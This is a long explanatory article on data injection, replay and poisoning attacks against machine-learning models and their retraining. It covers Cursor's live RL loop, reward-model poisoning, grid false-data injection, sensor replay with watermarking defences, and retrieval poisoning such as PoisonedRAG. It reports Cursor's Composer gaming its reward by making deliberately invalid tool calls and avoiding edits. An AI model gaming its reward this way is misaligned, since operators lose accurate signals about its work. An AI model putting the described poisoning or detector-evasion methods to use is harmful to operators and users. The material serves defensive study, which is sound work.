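# Data injection and replay attacks on machine-learning models and their retraining

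## What are data injection and replay attacks, and how does a live request become training data?

Data injection and replay attacks are two ways of misleading a machine-learning model through the data that reaches it. In data injection, an attacker places data they chose where a model will read it or learn from it, such as an invented temperature reading, a fake product rating, or a web page meant for a chatbot to find. In a replay attack, the attacker copies a genuine message or record and submits it again so that the receiving system accepts it as new. Both attacks can also target systems that don't use machine learning. But some operators of machine-learning models save the inputs, outputs and users' reactions and train the next version on them, so a bad input can keep doing harm long after it arrives.

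An injection attack feeds a model data that is false, or that is true but chosen to steer the model, while a replay attack resubmits genuine old data as if it were current. A U.S. Naval Academy lecture illustrates replay with the film *Ocean's 11*, in which thieves record a security camera's footage when nothing is wrong and later play it on the guards' monitors. Inspecting the footage would reveal no forgery because every frame came from the camera, but the guards wrongly believe it is live.

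*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a replay attack as the malicious or fraudulent repetition of a valid transmission, either by the original sender or by a third party who intercepted it. The first definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *replay attack* is narrower and covers only captured authentication or access-control information. The wider definition is more useful for machine learning, because the repeated data may be a sensor reading or a thumbs-up rather than a login, and a user can submit one honest rating fifty times without intercepting anything.

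Either attack can lead to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make the trained model behave as they want or perform worse overall. A poisoned record is a single training example, vote, document or reading that an attacker has placed in the data.

### Why encryption and a valid signature do not stop a replay

The standard example comes from *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks*, Syverson's 1994 paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Ann signs an order to move money, using a key that only she knows, and sends it to a machine that checks the signature and makes the transfer. Eve copies the message in transit and sends it again later. She cannot forge Ann's signature, but she only has to guess which message was the order. The signature is still valid, so the machine makes the transfer again, although the signature shows only that Ann wrote the order, not that she wanted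 it carried out twice.

Encryption in transit has a similar limit. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has an option called early data, or 0-RTT, which lets a returning client send a request in its first message, encrypted under a key from the previous session, instead of waiting for a new key. Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019) warns that these requests are not protected against replay, because an attacker can resend the encrypted bytes without reading them. The application therefore has to learn from its TLS software which requests came as early data. It can then refuse early data for operations that are not idempotent, meaning those that have a different effect when performed twice, or it can require a nonce, a value accepted only once, and check it against a record shared by all its servers.

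The warning applies only to early data, not to all TLS traffic. But encryption doesn't stop the original sender from opening a new connection and submitting the same event again. Each submission adds another row to the training log unless the event carries an idempotency key, an identifier that makes repeated submissions count as one. A duplicate row can give the event extra weight in training.

Signatures also leave gaps unrelated to timing. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, the internet standard for signing web requests, cautions that a valid signature does not prove that the appropriate party signed. An attacker can sign with their own key, so the receiver has to check that the key belongs to someone entitled to send the message. The standard by itself also does not cover the body of a message. The signer has to add a digest (a short fingerprint of the content), and the receiver has to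 compare it with the content that arrived. If the receiver checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the content without changing the digest.

Freshness checks also have limits. A copied message can still pass a timestamp check if it arrives soon enough, and a nonce prevents this only while the receiver keeps a record of the values it has seen. Syverson shows that freshness checks alone help only against what he calls classic replays, in which the message comes from an earlier exchange. They don't stop an attacker from carrying a message between two exchanges that are open at the same time, because both are fresh. Tying each message to its own exchange stops that, but an attacker can still reuse part of a message later in the same exchange. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part prevents an attacker from replaying a message to its author, but not from delivering it late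 to the right recipient.

It is easy to make the same mistake in data pipelines by relying on one check where a different one is needed. If a web server checks a nonce and then discards it, that check doesn't prevent a training job from later reading the same log file twice.

### How long the harm lasts

The briefest harm is a single wrong answer, which the model computes from a forged or stale reading. Someone may act on that answer before the next genuine reading arrives, but the model itself hasn't changed, so results from later genuine readings are unaffected.

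Corrupting a document store has a longer-lasting effect. Many applications of language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents from a store when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the question. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), attributes many of the weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. An attacker who edits one document in the store can affect every answer that draws on it until somebody corrects or removes it. The edit does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

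Changed weights are the most persistent harm, because deleting a poisoned record from the store after a training run has used it does not remove its effect from the model. The operator can return to a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before that run and train again without the record. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same remedy for users who want their personal data removed from a model. Exact removal requires retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint, while approximate methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

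One input can spoil a model's answer, sit in a log that other software reads the next day, and enter a training run at the end of the week.

### One request in a retraining loop

In a retraining loop, an operator logs a deployed model's inputs, outputs and feedback and trains the next version on them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually concrete account of one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a developer's instructions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a high reward and less likely when they earn a low one. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science teaching site, dates the account to March 2026.

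Cursor trains on live traffic because it considers simulations fairly good at reproducing a developer's computer but poor at reproducing the developer. It serves a checkpoint to real users, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This account describes Composer 1.5. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

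The table shows one request moving through the cycle. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss attackers, so the right-hand column is an inference from the design they describe.

| Step | What happens | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A developer asks for a change; Composer reads files and command results | The user, and anyone who wrote a file that Composer reads |
| Output | The current checkpoint produces text, tool calls and edits | The model; people influence it only through the prompt |
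| User reaction | The developer keeps the edit, removes it or complains | The user, or a script that runs under the user's account |
| Log | Software in the editor turns the interaction into a signal and sends it to Cursor | That software, and so whoever controls the computer it runs on; Cursor's staff |
| Filter | Cursor's pipeline drops some examples and computes rewards for the rest | Cursor's staff |
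| Training set | Billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and their rewards form the data for one cycle | The pipeline, and anyone with access to its storage |
| Checkpoint | A training job calculates new values for all the weights | The training job, and anyone who can alter its code |
| Evaluation | Cursor runs the new checkpoint against test suites, among them its own CursorBench | The people who write and maintain the tests |
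| Release | Cursor deploys the checkpoint if it finds no significant regressions | Cursor's staff and deployment software |

An outsider can write directly only to the first few rows. Cursor runs every step after the log, and an outsider's influence has to get through the filter, the reward calculation and the tests. The tests can catch only the behaviour they sample.

The filter is an imperfect barrier because its rules also shape what the model learns. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. In a second case, the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not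 penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Neither case involved an attack, but both show that a small flaw in how data is collected or scored can change a deployed model's behaviour. An attacker with access to the inputs could look for the same kind of flaw. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also has a natural defence, since real users who want their work done will not put up with a model that games its reward. This defence requires a reward that captures what users want, which is a matter of good engineering when the users are honest. It can also fail if some users deliberately send false reactions, although the large batches that the method needs because its signal is noisy should also dilute any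 one person's contribution.

Jackson and colleagues do not list Composer's rewards. Daily Dose of DS gives examples, such as whether the user kept an edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor also used these measures to judge the result. In a comparison on live traffic, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often with the new training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Ordinary users produce both signals as they work.

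Cursor's older system shows more exactly how a reaction becomes a change in the weights. Tab predicts a developer's next action and displays it as a suggestion that the developer can accept with one key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

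0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent whenever it expects less than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. (The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of possible jumps to other places in the code.) The training method rests on the policy gradient theorem, which in its usual form reads

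∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the user's code, a for the suggestion, π(a | s) for the probability that the model suggests a in state s, and R for the reward. The user's keypress determines R. An acceptance pushes the weights towards making the same suggestion again in similar code, and a rejection pushes them away from it, a third as strongly in the simplified scheme. Cursor used this method to train a version of Tab that makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

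The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version now in training. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more of it. For Tab, one round of releasing a checkpoint and collecting data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If a pipeline labels each event with the checkpoint that produced it and drops events from earlier checkpoints, an attacker gains nothing by replaying a recording from last week, but a second copy that arrives within the same round could still count. Neither of Cursor's accounts describes such a check.

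Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers of language models train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months. This is one company's brief description of its rivals, and it gives no figures. A retraining loop of a few hours helps attackers because nobody can read much of the data before the model learns from it, but it also lets the operator ship a correction the same day. A loop of several months leaves time for inspection, but a fault that inspectors miss may stay in service until the next release.

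A retraining loop can also use sensor data, without users who vote or press keys. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for signs of attack. Because the plant's normal signals drift over time, operators often retrain these detectors on data from the plant's operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm when the real attack comes.

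### The training stages a record can enter

A language model goes through several stages of training before anyone uses it, and the effect a poisoned record can have depends a good deal on which stage it enters. The first stage is pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of raw internet text. Vassilev and colleagues describe the later stages using the example of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

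Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the dataset is small and high-quality, and each example raises the probability of the exact words in its response. Someone who can write a whole SFT example can therefore choose the response the model is trained to give. If the operator takes its examples from logs of real conversations, an attacker must first get the current model to produce the desired response, and then get that conversation selected for training.

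Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which response is better. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Some methods adjust the model on these pairs directly, while others first train a separate model to score responses. An attacker can poison this data without writing any text by switching the labels, so that training favors the worse response. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attack on classifiers label flipping, and note that degrading a model's overall performance this way may require a large percentage of poisoned samples.

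A reward model is such a scorer, trained on preference data to assign each response a number. Usually, the probability that response A beats response B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. During reinforcement learning, the main model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training favours those with high scores. The reward model also scores responses that no person has compared, so a false preference in its training data can affect prompts that the attacker never saw. Vassilev and colleagues report an attack that poisons human feedback so that a particular word or phrase, in any prompt, switches off the model's refusals. Tab's simplified reward comes from a fixed rule, so it needs no learned scorer. It is unclear from the published account whether Composer uses one.

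### What attackers want and what they can reach

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by what the attacker wants to break. For predictive models, such as classifiers, this can be availability, integrity or privacy, and for generative models they add getting around limits on misuse. Three kinds of poisoning matter most for retraining.

The crudest aim is to make the model worse overall, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers created spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages flagged so much legitimate mail as spam that nobody would want to use it. Operators can usually detect damage on this scale by monitoring ordinary measures of accuracy.

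A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. For example, it might make a chatbot state one false claim about one company. Performance on other inputs can stay the same, so the average score over many test questions may hardly change. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first published example, from 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. According to the taxonomy, backdoors are the only published attacks on predictive models that require control over both training and test data, because the attacker has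 to plant the trigger during training and present it again afterwards. A retraining loop may make this easier, since the attacker can do both through the same prompt box.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they can access. Query access means sending inputs to a model and seeing the outputs. Resource control means being able to change documents or web pages that a model will read at run time. Training data control means inserting or modifying training samples, sometimes including their labels. Control of the model's parameters or source code gives an attacker still more access. The taxonomy classifies knowledge separately. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker is in between. An outsider who has read Cursor's accounts has gray-box knowledge, with a fair idea of the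 loop but only a simplified version of Tab's reward.

An ordinary user of a model with a retraining loop starts with query access, and the loop turns part of that access into training data control. In what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the example and someone else supplies the label, as when a person uploads a malicious file to a security service and antivirus software classifies it. A Composer user, by contrast, supplies both the prompt and the reaction that serves as a label, but the model writes the response.

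The taxonomy's index of attacks has no separate entry for replay. The closest match is training data control, since resubmitting a record inserts a sample. But an attacker using replay needs only a genuine record that suits their purpose and a pipeline that will accept it again. They don't need to craft the record, mislabel it or know how the model works.

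## How can false or replayed sensor readings mislead a model?

An attacker who invents sensor readings has to make them consistent, because the software that receives them usually checks each against the others. Recorded readings are already consistent, so an attacker who replays them needs to know much less about the system.

### Injecting readings that agree with each other

Power-grid control centres use state estimation software to calculate quantities such as voltage angles from meter readings and a mathematical model of the grid. Operators use the estimates to prepare for breakdowns and to make decisions such as whether a generator should produce more. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed that an attacker who knows the model and controls the right meters can shift these estimates by any amount without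 setting off the standard alarm.

They used a linear approximation of the grid, in which

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any state x into the readings it should produce, and it depends on the layout and electrical properties of the grid. When there are more meters than unknowns, usually no state fits all the readings exactly. The software therefore finds the best fit by weighted least squares:

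x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives the more precise meters more weight. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the best fit leaves unexplained. A broken meter tends to disagree with the others and make the residual large. The alarm goes off when the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ so that ordinary meter errors rarely trigger it.

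Now suppose an attacker picks an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as the old one. The estimate has moved by c, but if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The attacker has added exactly what the meters would have shown if the state had really changed by c, so a test based only on the residual cannot distinguish the attack from a real change.

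For example, three equally precise meters might measure the same quantity and read 10, 10.1 and 9.9. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings, 10.

| Change to the readings | Estimate | Residual on each meter | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 to all three | 12 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 to the first only | 10.67 | 1.33, −0.57, −0.77 | 1.64 |
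| Add 0.3 to the first only | 10.1 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.28 |

Adding 2 to every meter reading moves the estimate by 2 and doesn't change the residual. Adding 2 to just one reading moves the estimate a third as much and makes the residual more than ten times longer. As the last row shows, an attacker with a single meter could still move the estimate by 0.1 without an alarm if the threshold were 0.3. Liu, Ning and Reiter call attacks that exploit this tolerance generalized false data injection attacks.

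The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters. With three meters measuring one quantity, a perfectly hidden attack requires all three, so the operator can prevent it by securing any one of them. In general, Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct a hidden attack. To rule out such attacks, an operator must therefore protect at least n meters.

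An attacker may need far fewer than m − n meters, because each quantity in a real grid affects only a small share of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points) and 1,122 meters, compromising ten meters was usually enough to inject a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen quantity. If the attacker didn't care which estimate was wrong, a search on an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find an attack using no more than four meters.

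These simulations assume that the attacker already has H, which is hard to obtain because maintenance and equipment failures often change the grid's configuration, and normally only the power company's control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are also inside protected substations. The linear model becomes less accurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack designed with it. Experienced operators may also notice an estimate that makes no sense, even if no alarm sounds.

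The estimates recover once genuine readings return, but control centres usually store their measurements. If engineers later train a forecasting model on those records, the false values could enter its training data with no sign of a fault.

### Replaying normal readings

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a model of sensor replay in which the attacker doesn't need to know anything like H. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, describes this attacker as able to read all the sensors, replace their readings and send harmful commands to the equipment. The attacker records the readings for a while during normal operation, then later plays them back to the control system while using the harmful commands to change the physical process. The replayed readings have the same statistics as live readings from normal operation.

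Unlike the grid estimator, the software in this model predicts each new reading from the previous ones and from its own commands. These predictions often fail to expose a replay, even though the software is now issuing commands in different circumstances from those in which the readings were recorded, because it corrects its predictions towards whatever readings it receives.

A simple example is a tank whose level changes by the amount a pump adds or removes, plus small random disturbances. At each step, the software predicts the level, moves that prediction 60% of the way towards the sensor reading, and sets the pump to correct half of the gap between this estimate and the target. When a replay begins, the current prediction may differ from the one the software made at the same point in the recording. The reading is the same in both cases, so the sensor correction reduces the difference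 to 40% of its size and the pump command halves what is left. Each step therefore shrinks the difference to 20% of its previous size, and after five steps only 0.03% remains. The residuals are then almost the same as during the recording, so the detector raises an alarm no more often than in normal operation.

The general condition uses the matrix

𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC).

A describes how the plant's state changes when left alone, B describes the effect of control commands, and C converts the state into sensor readings. L determines how strongly the controller responds to the estimated state, and K determines how strongly the estimator responds to each reading. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. In the tank, 𝒜 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If 𝒜 is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any difference towards zero, the standard detector's alarm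 rate under attack falls to its false alarm rate. If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference grows and the probability of detection approaches one. The attacker doesn't need to calculate 𝒜 to carry out the replay, but can't be sure it will go unnoticed without knowing whether 𝒜 is stable.

The start of the replay is also risky for the attacker. If the tank was half full during the recording and is nearly full when the replay begins, the jump in the readings may trigger an alarm before the difference shrinks. A plant that runs steadily or repeats the same cycle gives the attacker more opportunities to switch from the live signal to the recording without a noticeable jump.

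Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known real attack to conceal itself with replayed sensor readings. It infected Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Part of its code closed valves around the centrifuges to raise the pressure inside them, while sending the monitoring system recorded readings from normal operation, which hid the sabotage from the people watching the plant. Another part changed the speed of the centrifuges. The code acted only when it found a particular arrangement of equipment, so its developers must have known a great deal about the plant. They needed this knowledge to sabotage the centrifuges, but replaying recorded readings required much less. Stuxnet did not involve a machine-learning model or retraining.

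### Physical watermarking and its cost

A timestamp or nonce can expose a copied network message, but it offers little protection if the attacker controls the sensor that creates the message. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal, which the attacker doesn't know, to its commands. The signal slightly affects the plant, and this effect should appear in fresh sensor readings. A recording contains the effect of an earlier signal, so the replayed readings don't match the software's predictions.

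In the tank example, the random signal changes how much water the pump moves at each step. Suppose the residual has a variance of 1 in normal operation and the random signal has a variance of 0.48. During a replay, the software's predictions reflect the new signal while the readings reflect the old one. Each signal adds 0.48/(1 − 0.2²) = 0.5 to the variance of the residual, so the average squared residual rises from 1 to 2. Without the random signal, it would return to 1 within a few steps.

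The cost is that the plant no longer receives the best possible commands. Engineers often measure control performance as an average of squared departures from the target and squared control effort, with a weight on each. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, the watermark increases this cost by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q],

where Q is the covariance matrix of the random signal, V is the weight on control effort, and S measures how much a disturbance to the plant's state will eventually cost. The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To apply the formula to the tank, let the random disturbances have variance 0.36 and the sensor noise variance 0.4, and let the weights be 0.5 on the squared level error and 1 on the squared pump command. The 60% and 50% corrections are then the best possible ones, V and S both equal 1, and the cost without a watermark is 0.48. The watermark adds (1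 + 1) × 0.48 = 0.96, so the cost triples.

Few operators would accept that cost, but they can use a weaker signal. In this example, a watermark with a tenth of the variance adds only 20% to the control cost, and the average squared residual rises by 10% during a replay. A rise this small is hard to detect in one reading but easier to detect when the detector adds up many, so the operator gets better control performance but a later alarm. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) proposed choosing the watermark to get the most detection for the performance lost. In a plant with several controls, an optimal watermark can vary them all together in one fixed combination instead of disturbing each independently.

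Other designs disturb the plant even less. One sends the watermark only periodically. Another puts it on the sensor readings instead of the commands. A device at the sensor transforms each reading, and a matching device reverses the transformation before the controller uses it. This doesn't disturb the plant when there is no attack, but the operator has to install and protect equipment at the sensors.

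Watermarks are also less effective against attackers who know more. Liu, Mo and Johansson cite a finding by Rubio-Hernán and colleagues that the early watermarking schemes fail to detect what they call cyber-physical adversaries. An attacker who knows how the plant responds and can observe the complete commands, including the watermark, can calculate readings with the expected response and send those instead of a recording. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues similarly conclude in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that ordinary detectors without watermarks can be ineffective against attackers who have a model of the plant and access to some of its inputs and outputs. Watermarking makes replay harder mainly because the attacker then needs knowledge of the system that replaying a recording would not otherwise require.

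### DynaMark's adjustable watermark

A fixed watermark disturbs a plant equally at all times, even when the detector finds no sign of an attack. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength. The system was designed for machine-tool controllers, which are often closed products whose internal workings their owners cannot inspect.

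At each step, DynaMark's neural network receives the latest measurement and the detector's estimate of the probability that a replay is under way. It then chooses the variance of the next random signal. The detector updates its probability using Bayes' rule, taking into account how often it misses attacks and how often it raises false alarms. DynaMark's training reward is

−ω₁‖φ‖₁ − ω₂‖y′ − y‖₂ + ω₃|0.5 − d|,

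where φ is the watermark, y is the measured position, y′ is the position without a watermark, and d is the probability of an attack. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ determine the importance of saving energy, keeping the machine on course and reaching a confident verdict. The last term is equally large when d is 0 and when d is 1, so it rewards confidence whether or not the verdict is correct. Accuracy therefore depends on the detector's error rates being right.

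Aftabi and colleagues first tested DynaMark on a digital twin (a simulation fitted to data from the real equipment) of a Siemens Sinumerik 828D controller. The simulated attacker replayed old measurements and reversed the control commands. The detector's threshold allowed about one false alarm every 200 samples. In all 40 runs, DynaMark detected the attack after one sampling interval. The detector never raised an alarm without a watermark, and raised alarms inconsistently with a very weak fixed watermark.

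DynaMark also used 70% less watermark energy than a strong fixed watermark with a variance of 2.5 × 10⁻³, but this choice of baseline favours DynaMark. When Aftabi and colleagues tried a range of fixed variances, detection improved quickly up to about 10⁻⁴, with little loss of control performance, and then levelled off. A fixed watermark with a variance near 10⁻⁴, 25 times smaller than the one used, would have been a tougher baseline.

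An adjustable watermark has a clearer advantage when the machine's behaviour changes as it operates. In a simulation of a stepper motor whose response depends on its speed and direction, the team compared DynaMark with five fixed watermarks designed for a single average version of the motor. DynaMark had the lowest median loss of control performance, and successive alarms during an attack came one to four samples apart. The fixed watermarks produced slower and more variable alarms. On a real stepper motor, DynaMark's estimated probability of an attack rose to 1 within five samples of the start of a replay. DynaMark was compared with fixed watermarks only in simulation, so the size of its advantage on a real motor is unknown.

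Aftabi and colleagues emphasise that DynaMark does not require a model of the plant in advance, but they did use one in their tests. They fitted four linear models to the motor's movements and trained the network in a simulation built from them. In their mathematical analysis, they also find that the watermark doesn't improve detection of injected readings, because the same injected error appears in the residual with or without it.

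### Detectors that retrain on the plant's own data

Many newer detectors learn a plant's normal behaviour from data instead of using equations written by an engineer. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, an autoencoder reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error of at least one sensor exceeds a threshold at every moment in a short window.

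Operators retrain such detectors to keep up with drift in the plant's signals. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier study of two datasets collected at different times from the same water treatment plant. The data had changed so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless.

In this attack, the attacker controls a sensor and wants the detector to accept a particular false signal later. For example, the sensor might report a low water level in a full tank so that the controller keeps filling it. The controller and the detector both receive the false readings. The operator retrains the detector only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker cannot simply insert the final signal and wait for the detector to learn it. Each false reading has to be close enough to what the current detector accepts to avoid an alarm.

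As a simplified example, suppose the detector tolerates an error of 0.2, the final attack requires a shift of 1.0, and each retraining fully adopts the latest readings as normal. Four shifts of 0.2 move the accepted level to 0.8, which puts the final attack within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the attacker needs nine shifts. Real retraining usually adapts more slowly, and in their experiments Kravchik and colleagues mixed the new data with part of the original training data.

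They tested two ways of choosing the false readings. The simpler one, interpolation, starts with a normal signal and moves it halfway towards the final attack. If the result would raise an alarm, the method takes a smaller step. Otherwise, it adds the result to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training process backwards to calculate how changing the poisoned readings would affect the trained weights, then changes the readings in the direction that helps the attack most. When poisoning made clean data raise alarms, the software added clean sequences until the alarms stopped.

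The main test used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 51 sensor and actuator values every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level and simulated them on the normal data. The table shows how many attacks succeeded within 300 iterations and how many poisoned samples, each a sequence of readings, the successful ones required.

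| Length of sequence that the detector models | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7, with 1–11 samples | 6 of 7, with 1 sample |
| 10 | 6 of 7, with 1–31 samples | 5 of 7, with 1–9 samples |
| 20 | 6 of 7, with 4–35 samples | 5 of 7, with 5–21 samples |
| 30 | 6 of 7, with 5–39 samples | 4 of 7, with 9–11 samples |

The attacks easily evaded detectors that modelled very short sequences. Longer sequences made the attacks harder and stopped some of them, because a false reading then has to fit a longer stretch of the plant's behaviour. The threshold also mattered. One attack, which lowers the reported water level by a millimetre a second, needed only one or two samples at the default threshold of 0.2, but at 0.1 it failed against every detector that modelled sequences of ten or more.

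Attacks were harder in tests on artificial, wave-shaped signals, where many required several times as much poisoned data as original training data. False signals that stayed within the normal range could also shift further than those that went outside it. With back-gradient optimisation, the largest shifts for most sequence lengths were 0.9 within the range and 0.4 outside it. Kravchik and colleagues see some inherent robustness in these results, because a long campaign gives human operators more time to notice and natural changes in the plant may undo the attacker's work. This argument is reasonable for large shifts but weaker for the SWaT attacks that succeeded after one or two samples.

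Lowering the threshold is the simplest defence they tested. On the SWaT data, it could be lowered to 0.05 without causing false alarms, although this might not be possible in a plant that changes more. Modelling longer sequences reduced the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by only 2–4%. They also ran two detectors together, one modelling sequences of 2 and the other sequences of 22, so that either could raise an alarm. On the artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to achieve a shift of 0.5 against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both. The second detector therefore gave the operator more time but did not prevent the poisoning.

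In the experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule could spread the false readings over longer intervals, but the attack would take more time. The algorithms were also too slow to calculate the false readings in real time, and the tests used recorded data rather than a live plant that could react to them. The experiments show that gradual poisoning can work against this type of detector, but not how often a real attacker could carry it out. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines contaminated training data in the same field.

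Replay could also interfere with retraining, though Kravchik and colleagues didn't test it. If an attacker replays old readings while the operator is collecting new training data, those readings are likely to pass the filter because the detector already accepts them. The detector would then keep learning the plant's old behaviour while the plant changed, and genuine readings could set off false alarms once the replay stopped.

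## Can an injected input keep working without retraining?

An injected input can keep working as long as software saves it and includes it in the model's later inputs. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers often add a store of text outside the weights. The store may hold reference documents, facts about a user, or an agent's records of completed tasks.

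The attack works only if poisoned text gets into the store, a later search retrieves it from among the legitimate entries, and the model acts on it. Published success rates vary widely, partly because some researchers began with an empty store and others filled it with legitimate records first.

### Poisoned documents

Retrieval-augmented generation usually searches by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software finds the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives the top few to the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for attacking such a system. The planted text must be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

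They met each of these conditions with a separate part of the planted text. One part resembled the question, and the other was a short false passage written by GPT-4. They planted five such texts for each of 100 factual questions in collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. The attacker did not need access to the model, the search software or the existing texts.

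In the smallest collection, the planted copies of the question and the false passages each worked less well alone than together. The search always returned the copies, but alone they succeeded only 3% of the time because they contained no answer. The false passages alone were limited to a 69% success rate because the search returned only about half of them.

The attack was easier than the size of these collections suggests. The search returned five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model rarely saw a correct source. A system should be harder to mislead if it retrieves more texts or already holds many good texts on the same question.

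Later tests found more varied results. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only on documents too short for the system to split into chunks. *DenialRAG* (2026) used a single document that explicitly denied the correct answer, and its results depended on the model and the defence. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack that needed the search to return two planted documents together succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to give a precise success rate, but they show that newer models are not immune.

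The direct remedy is to control who can write to the store. A company can restrict and review edits to its own documents, but not to pages it collects from the open web. Defences that work on the retrieved texts can cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack and a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before, which the attack success rate alone does not show.

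### Task records written through ordinary queries

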